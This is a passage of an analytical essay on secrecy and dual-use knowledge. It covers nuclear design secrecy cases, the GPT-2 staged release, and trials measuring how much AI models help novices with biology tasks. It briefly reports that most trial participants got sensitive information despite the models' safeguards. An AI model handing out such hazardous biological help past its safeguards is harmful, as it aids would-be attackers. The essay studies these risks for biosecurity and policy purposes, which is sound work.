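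When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, placing the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The result therefore applies only to employers that could attract such people, which would include many governments but few terrorist groups. Unlike the wartime scientists, the designers also knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns Over the Ease of Nuclear Proliferation*, recalls that General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, testified in 1945 that the world's scientists had learned more from the explosion itself than they could have from anything else. This advantage would seriously weaken a claim that inventing the bomb had been easy, but it matters much less to the question of what secrecy could still achieve in 1964, when everyone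 already knew the bomb worked.

Some conditions made the task harder than it would be for a real country. The three worked mostly part-time, and Frank noted that they had no wider group of equally talented colleagues with whom to discuss and defend their ideas. On balance, the experiment is good evidence that keeping fission designs secret would delay a competent state by a few years at most, but it provides little evidence about a small group without such physicists.

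Officials still withhold the experiment's bibliography, although everything in it was unclassified. In March 2026, *Nautilus* still described the project's documents as heavily redacted (*How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*). The secrecy makes some sense, because a list of the useful sources would spare a reader much of the searching that took up the designers' time. In Bostrom's terms, the list is an attention hazard. But without the list, outsiders can't check how much of the design came from open sources. The National Security Archive finds it hard to fault special protection for weapon designs but thinks the censors probably went too far, because they removed facts from one report that they had already released in another.

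### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 an American court had to decide whether the principle of the hydrogen bomb was already available to anyone who looked. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with an economics degree and a few undergraduate science courses, had spent about six months working it out for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine. He had no security clearance, but he read public sources, visited weapons plants and interviewed employees with the government's permission. The magazine sent his draft to the Department of Energy to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that much of the draft was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors declined, and the government sued.

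In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the magazine argued that any diligent seeker could find the information and that other nations already had it or could get it (Warren, 1979). The government conceded that some of it was public, but said that a core of the information had never appeared in print and that the danger lay in bringing the concepts together. Judge Robert Warren agreed. He found that public sources suggested several possible designs, but that none correctly described the type the United States used.

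Warren did not think the article would enable anyone to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but it might give a medium-sized nation "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He recalled that Joliot's team had once neglected part of the chain reaction in an equation, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also addressed the objection that other countries would get the weapon eventually, answering that "time itself may be very important" and pointing to German V-weapons that had arrived too late to change the war. He granted the injunction in March.

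Warren's argument depended on delay, but he had little evidence of how long the delay would be. He noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. But other countries may have lacked the industry or the wish to build one, so their failure to do so is weak evidence of how hard the principle was to discover. He also rejected a suggestion that he appoint a panel of experts to assess the danger, because he thought it would only add more opinions. An independent panel could at least have estimated how long a competent foreign team would need.

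The injunction also hampered public debate on this question. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told MPR (1979) that he could not discuss the article's contents or confirm or deny other published material. In *The United States vs. The Progressive*, witnesses critical of the government's case said the basic "secret" took up eleven lines of the manuscript. They thought an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could work it out from public documents.

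While the case continued, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report that officials had declassified by mistake on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. Warren ruled that the mistake did not put the report in the public domain. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. Hansen had worked out a less accurate design without seeing Morland's article. The government then abandoned its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November, as MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts. The restriction had lasted about six months.

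Two amateurs had come close enough to the secret to alarm the government, so it was plainly vulnerable to reconstruction. It is less clear whether they relied on open sources alone. Babcock and O'Toole (1979), in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, reported that Energy Department officials suspected sympathetic scientists at the government laboratories of helping the writers. The episode also does not show that a foreign programme learned anything from the article or needed it. It is consistent with the caution of the Livermore designers, since Morland described how the weapon worked but did not produce a design that anyone could trust without a test.

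The government's lawsuit probably gave foreign readers valuable information, because it indicated that Morland's article was substantially right. Before the suit, they would have had only one more plausible account to compare with the others in print. In a discussion published as *What We Have Learned about Limiting Knowledge in a Democracy* (Galison, Navasky and colleagues, 2010), the historian Peter Galison said that the article revealed little technical information and that the government revealed more by trying to stop it.

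### GPT-2

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly plausible English. It published a paper describing its method but released only a small version of the model, because it feared that people would use the larger versions to mass-produce fake reviews and news. Outsiders then rebuilt what OpenAI had withheld.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. In August 2019 it said that it planned to release the largest in a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the version already out changed its mind. Before it did so, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained their own copy and put it online. They and their colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that the security of a delayed release depended on the model being hard to replicate. To train their copy, they had to reconstruct the training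 data, which OpenAI had withheld. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading the reconstructed dataset almost 500,000 times a month.

The students Gokaslan and Cohen showed that, once OpenAI's paper was out, withholding the trained model could delay people with their skills and resources by months at most. They did not show that a spammer could or would have recreated it. Shevlane and Dafoe note that many people may be able to recreate a model from a paper when very few could have had the original idea, and in this case OpenAI had already published the idea. Gokaslan and Cohen wanted to demonstrate that partial publication was futile, but they helped make it futile by releasing their copy, which reached people who could never have trained one.

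Another replicator, a computer science undergraduate in Munich, was more hesitant. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he promised to release his version "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". From OpenAI's perspective, he was in the position of one of the other laboratories in the five-laboratory example, and he was inviting arguments against release.

When OpenAI released the full model, it acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate such models without its help, and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The lack of strong evidence can't show whether the delay was worthwhile. The model may never have been very dangerous, misuse may have gone undetected, or the delay may have prevented it.

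Gokaslan complained to Shevlane and Dafoe that researchers who find a software flaw often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI had waited much longer. That month gives the software's maker time to write a fix. No similar fix exists for people's readiness to believe plausible text, so OpenAI's delay had no natural end. Its main use was to give OpenAI time to learn. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the episode, the staged release left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI learned, for example, that detectors of machine-written text became more accurate when trained on the output of larger models. Outsiders trying to build such detectors would therefore have benefited from the version that OpenAI was holding back.

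## How much the information adds to an attacker's ability

An attacker who obtains dangerous knowledge still has to use it. Suppose the cattle laboratory publishes its alteration and a hostile group reads the paper. The group would also need a sample of the virus, someone who can do the laboratory work, and enough organisation to continue for months without breaking up or being caught.

Some invented figures show how these requirements interact. Without the paper, the group has a 20% chance of finding the alteration, a 50% chance of getting the virus and a 50% chance of holding together. If its members are amateurs, their chance of managing the laboratory work might be 2%. Multiplying the four figures gives a 0.1% chance of success. With the paper, the group is certain to find the alteration, so its chance of success rises to 0.5%, an uplift of 0.4 percentage points. If the group instead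 has two trained virologists and a 60% chance of managing the laboratory work, the paper raises its chance of success from 3% to 15%, an uplift of 12 points. The paper makes each group five times as likely to succeed, but the added risk is thirty times as large for the virologists.

A *bottleneck* is a requirement that holds a group back. The amateurs' main bottleneck is skill, which learning the alteration does little to improve. The virologists mainly lack knowledge of the alteration. How much a disclosure helps a group therefore depends largely on the group's *absorption capacity*, its ability to turn what it reads into something that works.

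Disclosures can also reinforce each other. If a second paper described an easier procedure that raised the amateurs' chance of managing the laboratory work from 2% to 20%, it alone would add 0.9 percentage points to their chance of success. The two papers together would add 4.9 points, more than the 1.3-point sum of their separate effects.

### Skill that no document contains

A nuclear weapons programme needs much besides information. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives an incomplete list that includes plutonium or enriched uranium, processing plants, money, and institutions able to manage a large construction project. The list also includes physicists, chemists, and specialists in materials and electronics. Much of what these people know is tacit.

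MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that tacit knowledge matters so much that the world could, in a qualified sense, uninvent the bomb. If weapons design stopped and the designers died without training successors, anyone who wanted to build the bomb again would have to repeat something like the original invention.

Their most striking evidence is the Soviet bomb, which they also discuss in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Soviet designers set out to copy it. They had some of Europe's best physicists and Stalin's full support but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent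 it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though some of its scientists had worked on the original, and ended up with a significantly different design.

Tacit knowledge mattered less than the four years suggest, because a country devastated by war also had to produce the plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this took a massive effort, and it may account for much of the delay. The Livermore experiment described earlier can't settle how much tacit knowledge matters, because under its rules the three designers didn't have to solve the problems of manufacture.

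Weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even programs of up to a million lines of code did not remove the need for human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling fast. These designers had some reason to stress how hard they would be to replace. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, as South Africa did to some extent, so their argument is more reassuring about advanced weapons than about crude ones.

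Biology adds a further difficulty because living organisms can change while people are working with them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, argues this in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which studies the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews the book and includes her reply. One of her examples is a controversial influenza experiment that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out. The published article was eight pages long and could not contain everything the team had learned. Skill is also easy to lose, and Aum Shinrikyo had failures after it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

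Organisational problems often held these programmes back. Soviet scientists sometimes falsified results under political pressure, and the American programme was poorly coordinated and repeatedly reorganised. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that hiding a programme makes such problems worse, because secrecy encourages bad management and bad science. Attackers therefore also lose scrutiny when they restrict information.

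Her evidence does not show that biological weapons are out of reach. She counts as success only a weapon that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and the United States and the Soviet Union both succeeded by that standard. She leaves out a salmonella attack by the Rajneeshee sect because it was crude and local. The only terrorist group she examines is Aum Shinrikyo, and she says it operated more like a state than most such groups do. She also warns against letting attackers try in the hope that they will fail, because "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another".

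If tacit knowledge and organisation are the main bottlenecks for attackers, publishing a paper with an alarming result is less dangerous than the result suggests, so withholding it prevents less misuse. This would no longer hold if these bottlenecks eased.

### Better tools and AI tutors

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Writing for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, they estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the foundational skills, which are common. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

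Part of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Jia and colleagues are concerned with people following laboratory protocols to produce a pathogen, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is concerned with a tested weapon that includes a means of delivery. Someone might produce a pathogen and have no prospect of building such a weapon. The figure for degrees is weak evidence about a novice working alone, because most graduates learned from teachers in equipped laboratories. But it shows that many people already have basic skills, and these people are more likely to be held back mainly by missing information.

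Automation may reduce the skill that a user needs. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. The demonstrations did not involve cells or animals, and experts still had to build the laboratory, prepare its chemicals and deal with some equipment failures. This need for experts fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, summarised by George Mason University (2024), that new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve, although the user no longer needs that expertise.

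An AI tutor might also help by telling a novice what to do next and what went wrong. It could explain some of the expert judgement that textbooks leave out, though the novice would still have to practise the hand movements. Researchers can measure how much this helps once they decide what to compare it with.

### Choosing the comparison

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing the misuse of open AI models, which anyone can download and run. The steps assess *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. An analyst first identifies the threat and the people likely to carry it out, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst next presents the evidence that the model increases the risk, considers how easily defenders could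 respond, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues discuss the example of fake sexual images of real people. Abusers already had photo-editing software, and online platforms already removed some of the images. Open image models made the problem considerably worse, because users could adapt a model to depict a chosen person and then share it with people who had no technical skill. Defence is hard because many of these models can run on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automatically finding software flaws, since attackers already had tools for it and defenders could use the models too. That judgement dates from February 2024 and may not hold for today's much stronger models.

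Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps of their framework and found six incomplete. Those six may still be correct, but they could not show by themselves that open models had increased the danger. For instance, showing that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens is not enough if the same information is on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues also note that their framework can't be used to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, or to anticipate dangers that nobody has thought of.

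A more general objection to measuring marginal risk is that the baseline rises with each release, as it does with a series of papers that each add little to the last. Suppose each new model makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than he was with existing models. Each release looks harmless, but the attacker is 2.6 times as likely to succeed after ten releases as he was at the start, and 6.7 times as likely after twenty.

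The remedy is to use two baselines. A company deciding whether to release a model should compare it with what is already public, because holding it back won't remove other models. A government deciding how much to spend on vaccines or surveillance should compare the present with a fixed date, such as the last year before chatbots became common. The framework permits both, since Kapoor and colleagues say analysts may choose other baselines, including hypothetical ones.

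### How an uplift trial works

An *uplift trial* compares how well two similar groups do the same task, one with an aid and one without it. In the best trials, researchers assign people to the groups at random, so any initial difference in ability between the groups is due to chance. Graders judge the results without knowing who had the aid. In AI trials, the comparison group can usually use the internet but not AI tools, so the trial measures what AI adds to internet access without it. To measure what a new model adds to existing ones, researchers would need another group with access to the models already public.

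Researchers usually report the result as a ratio. If 20% of the aided group and 10% of the unaided group succeed, the risk ratio is 2. They report it with a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. A trial needs enough *statistical power*, meaning a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Power falls when few people take part or when almost everyone fails, because chance can easily determine which group a handful of successes falls in. A result that is not statistically significant may mean that the aid did nothing, or that the trial had too little power to detect an effect.

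Two early studies, by RAND and OpenAI, asked people to plan a biological attack on paper. According to Kapoor and colleagues, both found that language models did not significantly increase access to the necessary information compared with the internet. RAND's participants used public models, which often refused to help. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students, and the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale while the students' rose by 0.25. Both studies appeared in early 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest.

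By 2025 the results had begun to change. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic ran trials with novices before releasing Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons. This finding contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues also point out that earlier studies had tiny samples, some of only 8 to 10 people. Results from so few people can justify precaution, but they give only a rough estimate of the effect's size.

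### Novices at the computer

Zhang and colleagues then ran a larger trial of their own, using eight sets of biology problems that people could solve at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each typically did one long task with or without AI. The hardest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

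Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Experts had attempted four of the problem sets without AI, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not using the models as well as they could have. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

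The interval is well above 1, so the uplift is unlikely to be due to chance. But much of the evidence comes from ten people who each answered many questions, and all participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. A fourfold gain in accuracy on biology problems also does not mean a fourfold gain in the chance of an attack. In the cattle example, the gain in accuracy would raise at most one or two of the four figures, and it might barely help a group whose main obstacle is a lack of hands-on skill.

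### Novices in the laboratory

By 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). To test whether AI models would help beginners with laboratory work, the research organisation Active Site and its partners ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone.

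The participants worked in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together safely modelled the work of making a virus. Staff gave them safety training and goals but no instructions. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals were less of an obstacle than in RAND's study.

Only nine people completed all three core tasks: four in the group with AI (5.2% of that group) and five in the group without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI greatly reducing success, having no effect, or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill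 Uplift* examines the predictions of outside forecasters, who had expected 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Partial results favoured AI slightly. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was wider and statistically significant among those who attended nearly every session. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that AI made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. On this evidence, a modest benefit is more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these novices and models.

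The trial also supports both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the novices without AI taught themselves to grow cells, a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor. That was far more than the researchers had expected. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show things that text can't describe. Yet almost nobody completed the whole sequence, even though they had the right materials and didn't need to hide.

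Poor advice explains some of the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations for one task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The task's first step, choosing materials, could be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis recorded that 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had also requested wrong ones, and that only 29 made their last attempt with the right materials and the right method. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

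Many participants were therefore held back by missing information, which the models failed to supply. The 41% figure may overstate the novices' manual skill, since the people who chose correctly were probably more capable or careful than the rest. Even so, most people with a workable plan failed at the lab work or ran out of time. Better advice would have given more participants a chance to succeed without guaranteeing success.

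### How old the tested models are

The laboratory trial used Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, among others. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 became available partway through. Zhang and colleagues tested mostly the same generation of models. As of December 2026, these models are about a year and a half older than the leading public models, which include Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

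Models have improved since these trials in ways that are relevant to the results. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly worded questions much less well. A RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risks. Many older tests no longer distinguish between models. Models can also now work through software that lets them plan and use other tools, which can make a system more capable than the model alone, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Participants in the 2025 laboratory trial, however, mainly typed questions and uploaded photographs.

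The 1.4-fold estimate is therefore out of date and probably understates what AI adds now. Finding out by how much would require another laboratory trial, because the 2025 trial showed that test scores can be poor predictors of laboratory results.

### Why results for novices say little about trained groups

A novice trial tests people who struggle with almost every step. A model may give a novice the missing piece of knowledge, but he may still contaminate the sample. A trained biologist could carry out the same advice, notice when it was wrong, and ask a better question. For this reason, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do.

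Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed AI's effect on participants' ability to grow cells. But they had deliberately recruited only beginners, so they were comparing people with very little experience to people with slightly more. Their results could not show what would happen with a team of graduates.

Most direct evidence about trained people comes from written plans. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Opus 4.5 model roughly doubled the scores of biologists with doctorates on a virology planning task. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the company described a trial with 33 participants in which experts with AI averaged 0.64 and experts with only the internet averaged 0.37. The graders judged that even the best plans were not fully workable. Anthropic was testing its own models, and writing a good plan is easier than carrying it out, but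 the results show that experts can still gain from a model.

AI can also improve laboratory procedures. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, had GPT-5 improve a standard procedure over several rounds of real experiments, and the model introduced a new mechanism for doing so. An experienced team could adopt such an improvement at once, but a novice might not manage the original procedure.

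A leading specialist may already know what the model would tell him, so people with more training do not always gain more from it. Moderately capable actors should gain the most, but no published laboratory trial seems to have tested them.

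## What outside reviewers find and what is lost without them

If the cattle laboratory withholds its paper, the loss depends on what other people would have done with it. Besides checking the finding and the laboratory's safety, they might have produced a vaccine that worked against the altered virus. Someone who knew the literature well might have pointed out that an earlier paper already described the alteration, so withholding the new one protected nothing.

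Scrutiny can therefore correct a false claim about a hazard, expose unsafe practice, produce a countermeasure, or show that a restriction is unjustified. Each requires different knowledge or materials. Vaccine makers usually need the virus or its genetic sequence. Reviewers judging a restriction need less laboratory material, but they have to know what is already public and what attackers can do with it, and few virologists know both.

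The benefits also overlap, so adding up the value of all four would count some of it twice. For example, if a reviewer shows that the vaccine works after all, nobody needs a new one, and the main reason for secrecy disappears.

### Number, variety and independence

If five reviewers each have a 20% chance of noticing a flaw, there is a 67% chance that at least one will notice it, provided that their misses are unrelated. In practice, their misses are usually related. Five virologists who trained in the same laboratory may all trust the same test, and if that test is faulty, five reviewers are little better than one.

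Variety among reviewers helps because people from other fields have different blind spots. The staff at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, were mostly nuclear physicists who knew little about how fluids behave under extreme pressure. A British consultant, Geoffrey Taylor, gave them much of their physical intuition about it. When the Danish physicist Niels Bohr arrived in December 1943, he found that urgent practical problems had drawn the staff away from studying fission itself, and his interest led to new experiments. Both men had official access to the secrets, so variety does not always require publication. But the project's leaders had to know whom to invite, whereas a published paper can reach a useful critic its author has never heard of.

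Independence affects whether a reviewer who sees a problem will say so. Two deaths at Los Alamos, both during experiments on *criticality* (the point at which nuclear material can sustain a chain reaction), show why having more people present is not enough. *Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) recounts that in August 1945 a researcher received a fatal dose of radiation when the only other person nearby was a security guard, who did not see what happened. The laboratory then banned doing hazardous experiments alone.

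On 21 May 1946, a colleague asked the physicist Louis Slotin to demonstrate how to bring a plutonium core close to criticality by hand. Several other people were in the room. Slotin offered to do it "in about two minutes". Raemer Schreiber, who was working there, said that in that case he was going to leave, but wrote a week later that he had not meant it seriously, because everyone trusted Slotin's ability and judgement. The core went critical, exposing eight people to radiation, and Slotin died.

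Schreiber defended Slotin against any charge of negligence partly by arguing that the observers, "by their silence, agreed to the procedure". Their silence is better evidence that they were poor reviewers. They understood the physics as well as almost anyone alive, but they deferred to the expert in front of them. Malenfant recommends that an independent person with laboratory experience of similar work review every such experiment. Slotin's demonstration was improvised, so no such reviewer had a chance to object.

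### Why the losses are hard to see

Investigators may be able to trace an attack to a published paper that the attacker used, but when a restriction prevents a correction, there is usually no event to investigate. The false claim still appears true, and the scientist who would have corrected it never learns of the error. Outsiders sometimes get evidence that nobody chose to release, as Japanese scientists did from the fallout of the American Bravo test in 1954, but a withheld paper leaves no such evidence.

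Even when an accident follows, investigators may not blame the restriction. They can easily record that an operator pressed the wrong button without asking why he did not know it was the wrong one.

An official deciding whether to release a document therefore has a stronger incentive to restrict it, because a harmful release might end his career, while a harmful restriction will probably never come to light. This helps explain why RAND's questions about mapping data covered only the danger of releasing it.

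Historians can study only the cases in which somebody eventually found the flaw. These cases leave out flaws that remain hidden and the many restricted documents in which an outsider would have found nothing wrong, so they can show how a restriction causes harm but not how often it does so.

### Uranium at Oak Ridge

The wartime bomb project told its sites little about one another's work. Los Alamos designed the weapon, while plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated out uranium-235, the explosive form of uranium. At one of these plants, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Y-12’s environment, safety and health history* (2014), managers did not tell workers what they were working on, so the workers did not know enough to judge which actions were safe. Managers therefore told them to do only what their instructions covered, exactly as described.

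Such a system is only as safe as the instructions. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that even the people in charge at Oak Ridge had missed a serious danger. Oak Ridge kept making mistakes in measuring how much uranium-235 its samples contained, and his colleague Emilio Segrè insisted on going there to see why. The Army objected that its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place, but eventually gave way. In the plant, Segrè saw people wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. They said they would, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

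The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and had reasoned that the plant would never hold that much. It did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far more effective at splitting uranium-235. A much smaller amount dissolved in water could therefore start a chain reaction and kill people nearby with radiation. According to Feynman, the Army took the staff's alarm as proof that nobody should have told the staff anything.

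Los Alamos then calculated how much material could safely come together, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found more danger than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed boxes stored together in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman replied that it was "impossible for them to obey a bunch of rules" they did not understand. He added that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed, using words his director, Robert Oppenheimer, had given him. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

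The boxes behind the wall support Feynman's argument. A rule limiting the number of boxes in a room would have allowed both piles, but someone who knew that neutrons pass through walls could have seen the problem. Once the staff had the explanation, they set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning their plants. Feynman returned a few months later to check the blueprints. Unsure what one symbol meant, he pointed to it and asked what would happen if "this valve" got stuck. The question was a lucky guess, but the engineers now knew enough to see why the answer mattered. They traced the pipes back and forth and told him he had found a fault.

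Feynman was a gifted storyteller recalling events from many years earlier, and he may have embellished some of this. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Richard P Feynman* confirms that he went to Oak Ridge to help with safety, but not what he found. His claim that the plant would have "blown up" is probably too strong. An accidental chain reaction at Y-12 in June 1958 exposed eight people to radiation. They spent 44 days in hospital and had health problems for months, but all survived and returned to work. An accident during the war could have been worse, but it would probably have threatened the people in one building more than the whole plant.

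Technical histories also suggest that secrecy was only part of the problem. Hugh Paxton, in an account reprinted in Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, explains that the wartime plants had to be designed before anyone could do the experiments that would have shown the safe limits. Those experiments needed enriched uranium and plutonium, which the plants had yet to produce. Los Alamos could have told Oak Ridge from the start that water made uranium-235 more dangerous, which Feynman says was elementary knowledge at Los Alamos, but it could not have supplied measured limits because nobody had them.

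Some designers at Oak Ridge may not have needed the warning. In *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue*, Callihan (1985) wrote that he was "confident" that the designers of the K-25 gaseous diffusion plant had recognised the danger early and guarded against it as far as their knowledge allowed. He had led criticality experiments at Oak Ridge, so he was well informed, but he was also loyal to his former employer. The formal study he describes began only in 1945. His letter is about K-25, and Feynman does not say which plant he and Segrè visited, so both men may be right.

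The danger that Segrè noticed therefore came partly from missing data and partly from secrecy, and a visitor with a security clearance was enough to reveal it. Neither he nor Feynman was fully independent, since they worked for the same wartime project. But they did not answer to the plant's managers, and Oppenheimer's threat to disclaim responsibility gave Feynman some power over the colonel. The episode is good evidence for sharing safety information between the parts of a secret programme, but weak evidence for publishing it, because the visit worked without publication.

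Feynman also gives a rough measure of how much secrecy slowed work inside Los Alamos. A group of young soldiers was running calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and had solved three problems in nine months. Feynman got permission to tell them what they were working on, and they solved nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate. Some of this gain must have come from other changes, since Feynman had just replaced a supervisor who had stopped supervising, and the group learned to run several problems at once. But the soldiers also began inventing better methods, including a way to correct an error without repeating the whole calculation.

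### Botulinum "type H"

At Oak Ridge, secrecy hid a danger. In the case of botulinum "type H", it protected a claim that exaggerated one.

Botulinum toxin is the bacterial poison that causes botulism, which doctors treat with antitoxins. In October 2013 researchers at the California Department of Public Health announced that they had found a new type of the toxin in bacteria from an infant with the disease. They reported that its genetic sequence differed substantially from those of the seven known types, A to G, and that the antitoxins effective against those types did not neutralise it. They asked to publish without putting the sequence in a public database, where it might help someone make the toxin. According to Lewis and colleagues, the journal agreed "[b]ecause no antitoxins as yet have been developed" against it.

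The apparent lack of a treatment was a sensible reason for caution, since an untreatable poison is more useful to an attacker, but it was an equally good reason to share the sequence, because somebody had to develop a treatment. Lewis and colleagues argue that the restriction severely reduced the number of groups that could work on one. The restriction also made it harder to check whether existing treatments really didn't work.

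After other laboratories received the bacteria, their results contradicted the original papers' claims that the botulinum toxin was a new type and that existing antitoxins could not neutralise it. Government scientists made the genome public in late 2014 and described the toxin as a mosaic of two known types. In 2015 a team led by Susan Maslanka at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported, in a paper that appeared in print in 2016, that the toxin was a hybrid with regions resembling types A and F, and that the existing antitoxin against type A neutralised it. The sequence had been out of public view for about a year, and the claim about antitoxins had stood for more than a year and a half.

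Nobody seems to have calculated the harm caused by the delay, but it was probably small. The toxin was known from a single patient, and no outbreak followed. The main losses were time and any effort spent on countering a toxin that doctors could already treat. The harm could have been greater if an outbreak had occurred in 2014, because doctors might have believed they had no effective antitoxin when they had one in stock.

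The missing sequence also can't explain the whole delay. To test an antitoxin, a laboratory needs the toxin or the bacteria that make it, and permission to handle them. But specialists who saw the sequence could have noticed the resemblance to type A and known which antitoxin to try first.

The restriction probably prevented little misuse in return. Lewis and colleagues think the worst case was a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe. Past weapons programmes had struggled to spread even very lethal toxins, and a terrorist group would need considerable skill to turn the sequence into a weapon. They therefore lean towards at least limited disclosure. In hindsight the case for secrecy was even weaker, because an existing antitoxin neutralises the toxin, which leaves it with little advantage over the older types for an attacker.

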